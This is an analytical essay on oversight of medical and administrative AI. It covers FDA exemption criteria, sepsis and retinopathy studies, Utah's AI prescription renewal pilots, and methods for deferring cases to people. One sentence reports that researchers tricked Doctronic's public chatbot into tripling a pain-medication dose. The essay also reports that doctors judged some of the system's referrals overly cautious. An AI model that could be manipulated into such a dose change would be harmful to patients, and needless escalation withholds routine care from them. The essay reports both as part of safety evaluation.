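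The fourth criterion comes close to a legal definition of an advisory output. A program that suggests treatments for kidney failure can meet it by showing which guideline it applied, how the patient's data match it, and which expected data were missing. The FDA also recommends that developers describe plainly how they built and tested the algorithm, even if it is proprietary.

One of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails this criterion. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but the doctor can't tell which facts the software took from the record or which of them mattered most, so it counts as a device.

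The criterion concerns what the software lets a doctor do, so the software stays exempt from device regulation even if a doctor accepts every recommendation after two seconds. The exemption therefore has the weakness that Green found in oversight policies generally, which is that nobody is required to find out whether the doctor's checking works.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to be exempt from the device rules. The law firm Covington notes that this requirement was hard to apply when only one option was clinically appropriate. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation in such cases and meets the other criteria. For example, a program may name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays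 and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA did not change its reading of the law, so it could start enforcing the rules again. It also did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers are the first to judge whether their own product qualifies.

A single recommendation is closer to a presumptive output than a list is. If the software lists three antibiotics, the doctor has to choose one, but if it recommends only one, she can accept it without thinking of an alternative. The list would not make her think much harder, though, if two of the three were drugs that nobody should prescribe.

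The FDA's rule on software for time-critical decisions has hardly changed since 2022. Such software still doesn't qualify for exemption from device regulation, but the FDA now excludes it under the fourth criterion instead of the third, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can be exempt, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. The guidance gives no general cut-off between the two.

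It is sensible to demand evidence when nobody has time to check the software, because its accuracy matters most then. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as one example of a device.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alarm from the medical records company Epic shows what can happen when hospitals adopt an advisory tool without independent testing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, which estimated each patient's risk every few minutes or hours and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

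*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

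| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, and those alarms could have been very useful. But there was only one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alarm, and staff who answer 37 unhelpful alarms have good reason to pay less attention to the next one.

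A later study at the same university, published in 2024, found that before doctors had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood), the model did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. Much of its apparent performance came from data that doctors generated after they suspected an infection. A nurse could not have noticed this even by carefully reviewing an alarm, because the problem only shows up across thousands of patients.

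Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures do not describe its current product. They do show that making an output advisory does not protect against a bad model if the clinician has no better information about the patient's risk.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but many patients skip their yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, as the first medical AI to give a screening result that no clinician has to interpret.

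The software's designers limited it to deciding whether an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy has a more than mild form of retinopathy. It works with a specified camera. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result and prompts the operator to retake them. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result return for another test in 12 months.

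These limits also reduce the harm from mistakes. A false positive usually leads to one unnecessary appointment with an eye specialist, who corrects the error. A false negative is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next yearly test to catch it in time. The output decides who gets a referral, but a doctor still decides on treatment.

The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after brief training, and a specialist reading centre assessed the patients separately with more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). The minimum standards, fixed in advance,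 were 85% and 82.5%.

Of the 581 negative results, 25 (about 4%) were wrong, as were 65 of the 238 positive results (27%). The error rate for positive results would be unacceptable if they led to surgery, but it is quite reasonable when they lead to an eye appointment.

### Screening in everyday use

The results of one trial do not carry over to every similar product. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy algorithms on images from about 24,000 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity, the share of people with disease whom they detected, ranged from 51% to 86%. Some were already in clinical use somewhere in the world. The study did not disclose which algorithm belonged to which company.

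Poor photographs are a common problem outside trials. When Google tested its system in Thai clinics, nurses often worked in rooms that were too bright, and the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. A strict quality check prevents wrong answers but reduces coverage, the share of cases the system settles itself.

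More recent results from India are better. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) covers a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites where Google's system was in routine use. The system detected 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. Because severe disease was rare, only about half of the patients it flagged as severe cases actually were. The study is valuable mainly because the developers kept checking patients after launch, including those the software had cleared.

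For a patient who would otherwise go untested, having the test matters more than its accuracy. In a trial at a Baltimore hospital, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral and some education. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see an eye specialist, so the benefit of even a correct binding output depends on follow-up care.

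### Doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI

AI that screens for retinopathy decides without a doctor. Most medical AI instead advises a doctor, on the assumption that the two together will do better than either alone. Trials with language models only partly support this assumption.

Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases that required decisions about treatment and further care rather than diagnosis. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors who could use it, so the trial does not show that the doctors added anything to its answers.

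In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who goes first. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The difference between the two ways of using AI could easily be due to chance. Both produced higher scores than working without AI, but lower scores than the AI alone.

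Wrong advice can also make doctors perform worse. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while those who saw only correct suggestions scored 85%.

All three trials used models much less capable than those of late 2026, so AI alone would probably do better now. They also used written cases, in which somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record. This favours the AI, because gathering and selecting that information is much of a doctor's work.

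In a more realistic test in Nairobi in 2025, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI assistant. The assistant checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the final decisions. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

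A randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, called MASAI, offers stronger evidence from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each scan and sent most to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The final results, published in January 2026, compare cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse. Radiologists in that group also did 44% fewer readings.

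The Swedish software decided how much of the radiologists' time each scan received, but it did not give women a diagnosis. This kind of divided work looked promising in the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues.

These gains may come with a loss of skill. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors there began using AI to spot precancerous growths. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. But if doctors do lose skill this way, they would be less able to catch the software's mistakes.

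### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah plans to go further than these trials by removing the doctor's advance approval. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let companies test products that would otherwise violate them.

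The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or old label. The software compares it with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent tests and whether the medicine is working. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the software refers the patient to a doctor.

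The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners. Controlled substances are excluded. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out all injectable drugs. The state later removed from the list butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

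This is mostly one-sided automation, because the system either approves a renewal or passes it to a doctor. But if the software cannot confirm the patient's identity or read the prescription, it tells the patient it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. A patient with a damaged label could therefore be refused without a doctor seeing the request.

Doctors' involvement was to shrink in three phases. A doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system would send renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors would review them all afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

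The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 240 renewals for blood-pressure drugs and 10 for blood thinners could have led to automatic renewals of both.

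Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and the state must decide on any extension.

### What Doctronic's first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

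| AI's output | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

In phase two, the 655 and the 65 would both go straight to the pharmacy. The 65 are not necessarily mistakes, because a doctor who asks for a recent blood test may find that it was normal. A second doctor who reviewed these cases usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 in every 1,000 requests that neither would have approved without more information.

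The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour because a second doctor checked only the cases in which the first had objected. A second doctor would presumably have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to its medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, though two doctors can agree on a renewal and both be wrong.

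The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the company's sample was small. If it had included 250 requests, for example, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and sampling error alone would mean the agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient misunderstood the question, neither the software nor the doctor would see a problem in the file. This is a realistic concern. Bean and colleagues (2026) found that language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of written medical scenarios, but members of the public who described the same scenarios to the models identified one less than 35% of the time. Doctronic's software has a much easier task than open-ended diagnosis because it asks set questions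 about a known drug, but finding out what it misses would require interviewing some of the patients separately.

### What 100 or 250 patients can rule out

Utah's other prescribing pilots have similar stages. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with it more than 98% of the time in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Both its reported 91% agreement rate and the more generous 97% figure are below the 98% threshold for Legion's first stage.

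Nolla Health's pilot is the first in which the AI may start a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that adults send facial images and answer questions to get creams and other topical drugs for acne. In the first stage, of 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription in advance. In the second, of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The first stage began in autumn 2026, and the pilot is due to end in October 2027.

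By the rule of three, a stage with no serious errors still leaves room for the following rates.

| Stage with no serious errors | Cases | Upper 95% limit | Serious errors possible per 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Doctronic, first phase | 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| Nolla, second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| Doctronic, second phase | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

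These samples can reveal a system that is often wrong. If 5% of its prescriptions were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be only 0.6%. But the samples are poor at finding rare problems. A dangerous drug interaction that comes up once in 500 requests has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 250. With about 190 drugs on Doctronic's list, many would appear only once or twice in 250 renewals, if at all.

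Agreement targets leave even more room for error. A system could meet Legion's first target with four disagreements in 250 cases, although its true disagreement rate might be as high as about 3.6%. Most disagreements are minor, so this rate does not measure harm. But an agency should set a separate limit for errors that could seriously injure someone, because a system can make a few of them and still have a high agreement rate.

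A small sample may well be enough for acne creams. A poorly chosen cream usually causes irritation or does nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The state also excludes oral drugs, severe acne, minors and pregnant patients. The wrong dose of a blood thinner, however, can cause a stroke or a major bleed, and 250 renewals without either would be weak reassurance. Utah's office says it demands more evidence as the potential harm increases, but Doctronic's threshold is 250 renewals for every group of medications.

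The state's general description of oversight for pilots like Nolla's gives stricter rules than ASCO's account does. The rules require two independent doctors to approve each early prescription, at least 95% agreement, and no missed safety exclusions across "hundreds of cases". If those rules apply to Nolla, 100 patients would not be enough for it to advance.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

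On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. They wrote that the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and argued that a prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), they feared that patients would "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

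This is a reasonable worry, but doctors' offices also renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The pilot should be judged against what those offices catch, but it has no comparison group. Utah could randomly send some requests through the usual process, then count how often each route finds an outdated drug and how many patients run out of medicine while they wait. Without such a comparison, it will be hard to tell whether the pilot helps. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

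Utah replied to the board the next day in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. News From The States reports that the state could still modify or cancel the program if the system missed its safety benchmarks. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care".

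The reply is convincing about phase one but does not settle whether phase two would be safe. Doctors approve everything in phase one, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the doctors and the AI together. The state also said in its status report that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on the later phases. In a letter that June, it argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to work independently. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair, including evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. It also cited the cases in which doctors wanted more information as a reason to keep doctors involved.

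The college is right about agreement rates, but its standard might be hard to meet in advance. Nobody can fully measure how a system performs without a doctor's prior approval until it has worked that way for some patients. Phase two could provide this evidence at fairly low risk if it began with the safest drugs and doctors reviewed each renewal within hours, before most patients had taken many pills.

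Utah has since answered some of its critics. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation and pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has now started an independent evaluation, set up a joint working group with the board and tightened the rules for advancing. It also bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover.

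### Who is responsible in the later phases

Even in phase two, each prescription will carry a licensed doctor's name. The state describes the renewal as approved by a doctor, either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. But the contract also protects doctors from state discipline merely for being named as the prescriber when they relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. The software would in effect decide the renewal, though formal authority would rest with a doctor who might never have seen the prescription.

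Pharmacists are another check. They can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. This helps most with problems that show up in pharmacy records, such as an interaction with another drug. A pharmacist is much less likely to know that the patient has started fainting.

Federal law is also unsettled. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals as a device, so an AI that renews prescriptions directly does not seem to qualify for the exemption. But Covington notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-generated renewals. A state can't waive federal rules, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

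### Keeping the evidence current

A pilot's early results apply to the version of the system that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations too cautious. That could spare some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 a needless wait, but some of the extra approvals would probably be wrong. The company should repeat the advance review for the kinds of cases it newly approves, because the state can learn little about them from the first 250 results.

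Axios reported that researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication, and that Utah's version has separate safeguards. The state concluded that those safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users. An update could weaken a safeguard without affecting ordinary requests, so a company would also need to repeat attacks like the researchers' after each major change.

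Random checks in the last phase will find common faults but may take months to find rare ones. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 200, or about five a month. In a given month, a 5% sample has only a 22% chance of including any of these errors, and a 10% sample has a 39% chance. Doctors could find them sooner by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the rest.

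The pilots can also return to closer oversight. For pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's, Utah requires companies to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to reviewing every case. This limits the damage from a fault that someone notices. But a slow harm, such as that from years on the wrong blood-pressure drug, may involve no single incident to report, so the state would have to look for it in patients' later health records.

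## How a system can measure that a case is beyond it

Doctors thought many referrals from Doctronic's software were too cautious. Any system that settles some cases and refers others needs a way to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Most methods start from a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Points formulas, machine-learning models and language models can all produce one, and the system refers cases that score below a cut-off.

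### Chow's rule and the coverage curve

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for setting the cut-off. It compares expected losses in the same way as the two cut-offs for benefit claims, but assigns every error the same loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for a referral, the system should answer when its confidence is above 1 − c and otherwise refer the case. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2. The system answers yes if the chance of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form that also covers errors with unequal losses.

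In a hypothetical test, a system answers 1,000 cases and staff check every answer. Each row of the table shows the result if the system answers the cases in that row and the rows above it, and refers the rest. A referral counts as a fifth of an error.

| Confidence | Cases | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% | 128 |
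| 90–95% | 200 | 14 | 60% | 3.7% | 102 |
| 80–90% | 150 | 22 | 75% | 5.9% | 94 |
| 65–80% | 150 | 42 | 90% | 9.6% | 106 |
| 50–65% | 100 | 42 | 100% | 12.8% | 128 |

The cheapest cut-off is 80%, as Chow's rule predicts. The table also shows why an error rate means little without the coverage. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate for this system, but the system would have to refer 60% of the cases to achieve it.

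At the 80% cut-off, the 250 referred cases include 84 of the 128 that the system would have got wrong. Reviewers therefore receive much harder cases than average, and will probably make more mistakes on them.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were exactly right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in practice, and cites work showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the system were overconfident, and 45 of the 150 answers in the 80–90% row were wrong instead of 22. Referring all 150 cases would be only as bad as 30 wrong answers, but the rule would still have the system answer them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of these methods, also warns against using Chow's rule with estimated scores. An agency can avoid the problem by choosing its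 cut-off from a table of checked cases like this one. The scores then only have to put cases on the correct side of the cut-off, so it does not matter whether a score of 96% should be 88%.

### Learning to defer

A single cut-off treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that also accounts for where the reviewer is strong or weak. In the paper's example, a model often misses non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark colour. Referring those cases to a doctor makes things worse if the doctor misses even more of them.

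With some invented numbers, the two methods give opposite answers for both types of case.

| Type of case | Model is right | Doctor is right | With an 80% cut-off | With learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 90% | 97% | Model decides | Doctor decides |
| Non-pigmented | 70% | 60% | Doctor decides | Model decides |

For 100 cases of each type, the cut-off produces 150 correct decisions and learning to defer produces 167.

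*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the most accurate rule is to refer a case when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence in its best answer. If the expert's time has a price, the gain in accuracy must also be worth that price. With an expensive doctor, for example, seven extra correct decisions per 100 pigmented cases might not justify 100 referrals.

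To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "refer" to the list of possible answers. For each past case, training minimises

−log p(right answer) − m × log p(refer)

where m is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for making the right answer more probable. The second rewards it for making "refer" more probable, but only in cases the expert got right. In use, the system refers a case if "refer" scores at least as high as every real answer.

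Training a model together with its referral rule can work better than adding the rule to a finished model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and an expert who is always right on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. With joint training, it can then specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

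Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, but with simulated decision-makers. They made one unreliable by reversing its decisions about younger defendants 30% of the time. The system learned to refer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to this decision-maker, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. This shows that the method can find a flaw the researchers planted, but it is weaker evidence about real judges, partly because the simulated decision-maker also saw whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently.

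A court would also struggle to collect the training data. It would need both the judge's decision and the right answer for each past case, but nobody knows the right answer for defendants the judge jailed (the selective labels problem).

### When to send a person in

Reviewers are often most useful when they have information the system lacks, for example because they can phone the claimant. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that this advantage makes good referral harder. To refer the right cases, a system must predict where the reviewer will do better, and it can't fully do this if the reviewer's advantage comes from facts outside the file. A caseworker may know that a local employer always reports wages late, while the system sees only an ordinary payslip and keeps the case. Randomly checking cases the system keeps is one way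 to find out how often this happens.

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from about 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. The paper's system adjusts its referrals to the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions, and it did better than standard learning to defer on three tasks, though again with simulated experts. It also needs someone to check the expert's decisions quickly, which is hard in a benefits office where an appeal may take months. If radiologists do get worse by late morning, a hospital could give them a break instead of leaving more scans to the software.

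A system can also ask a person about only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and a rule chose a few aspects that would also get human ratings. Predictions of a paper's average review score were about as accurate with human ratings on three aspects as with human ratings on all ten.

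It worked poorly to choose the aspects on which the model would probably disagree most with people. If a model rates every paper two points too high, it always disagrees with the reviewers, but subtracting two points corrects this without their help. People add more when the model gives similar ratings to papers that reviewers rate very differently, provided those differences affect the final score. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the human ratings from old reviews, so their results are probably optimistic. But the approach could suit a benefits office, where a caseworker might only need to find out whether a payment is about to end rather than redo the whole claim.

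*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives another reason not to hand the whole case to a person. If the person and the model each have part of the relevant information, a person who decides without the model's output lacks the model's part.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The agency chooses in advance how often the set will contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time.

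Suppose a claim can have three outcomes: eligible, ineligible, or eligible under another programme. The agency takes 99 past claims with known right answers, called the calibration set, and records the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds the 90th, which is, say, 25%. For each new claim, the prediction set includes every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

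| New claim | Eligible | Ineligible | Other programme | Outcomes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Eligible |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Eligible, ineligible |
| C | 40% | 32% | 28% | All three |

If the new claim is like the 99 old ones, the probability the model gives to the claim's right answer is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 such probabilities. It has a 90% chance of being among the top 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will usually produce larger sets.

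Claim A has only one outcome in its set, so the system could settle it, while B and C should go to a person. If no outcome reaches the cut-off, the set is empty, which is also a good reason to refer the case. The set may also help the person who gets the referral. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites interviews in which clinicians described using such sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

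The 90% guarantee applies to all claims together, so the error rate among the automated decisions can be higher than 10%. Suppose the question is yes or no, and 700 of 1,000 claims get one answer while 300 get both. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so if 100 sets miss the right answer, all 100 are among the 700 claims that the system would settle, which is an error rate of about 14%. An agency should measure the error rate on claims with one answer separately before automating them.

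The guarantee is also an average over all claimants. If 90% of claimants belong to a group whose sets contain the right answer 93% of the time, the overall rate is still 90% when the rate for everyone else is 63%. Calibrating each group separately can fix this if the agency has enough checked cases for each one.

A change in conditions can break the guarantee for everyone. After a new law or a wave of layoffs, new claims no longer resemble the calibration set, and the true rate could be much lower than 90%. The agency needs newly checked cases to measure the new rate, so it should refer more claims until it has them.

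Experiments in which people make the final decision give mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a study of 600 paid participants, people who saw the sets classified things more accurately than those without help, but not consistently faster. The sets could make people less accurate on groups on which the model did particularly badly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that on most tasks the sets helped some groups more than others. Giving every group the same hit rate made this worse, perhaps because groups the model handles badly need larger, less helpful sets to reach that rate.

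### Unfamiliar cases and missing facts

A confidence score can be high for a case unlike anything in the system's training data, because many models calculate it by comparing the possible answers only with each other. Suppose a model gives each answer a raw score for how well it fits, and the two best answers to one case score 20 and 18. The standard formula turns that two-point difference into 88% confidence. If the two best answers to another case score 6 and 3, neither fits well, but the three-point difference gives 95% confidence.

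*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) separates two signals in models that match images to text descriptions. A small difference between the two best match scores suggests a close call. A low average of those two scores means that the image matches none of the descriptions well, which suggests an unfamiliar case. The distinction is useful for referrals because a close call can go to an ordinary reviewer, while an unfamiliar case may need a specialist or reveal a gap in the system. Sahoo and colleagues tested the signals on familiar kinds of object in different surroundings, so their results do not show how well a low average identifies something entirely new.

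Missing facts are easier to detect, as long as the software doesn't fill them in. Kansas's batch system skips cases with no date of birth. MiDAS instead filled in missing weekly wages by dividing quarterly wages by 13, and the invented figures then looked like any other data.

A better approach is to try several plausible values for the missing fact and refer the case to a person if the decision changes. If the software has only a quarterly wage total, it could assume five weeks of work and then thirteen. If only one assumption produces a debt, a person should decide the case. If the decision is the same either way, the missing fact doesn't matter.

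### Disagreement between repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a system can ask it several times and refer the case if the answers differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent current models are by asking 18 of them 544 questions that are easy for people, six times each. The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions.

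The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%. The last column of the table shows what this figure would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
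|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models did much better than they would have with independent errors, because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. This concentration makes the models more consistent but their errors harder to detect, because asking again won't reveal an error if a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

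Suppose a system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases. Half come from 15 cases in which it always gives the same wrong answer, and half come from 150 cases in which it has a 10% chance of being wrong each time. If it runs every case three times and refers those with any disagreement, it will refer about 40 cases and catch nearly all the occasional errors, but it will miss the 15 that it makes every time.

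Changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the documents, may catch some of those. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures in only one version, and the model got the other three right on every try. But Kelly and colleagues did not test this as a way to decide which cases to refer, and some of their changes also altered the correct answer.

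Asking a different company's model is a limited check, because different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. For one question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these error rates do not carry over to benefit files or prescriptions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, such as miscounting objects. The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People got about 91% right in a single try at one version from each family, below the best models' scores, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

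### Errors that confidence cannot reveal

All these methods measure how well an answer fits the data and goal the system was given. If the goal is wrong, the system can give confident, consistent answers that are still wrong. A model may predict nearly perfectly which claims officials refused in the past, even if many of those refusals were unlawful. These methods would have detected no uncertainty in MiDAS, because its rules always treated a missing reply as fraud.

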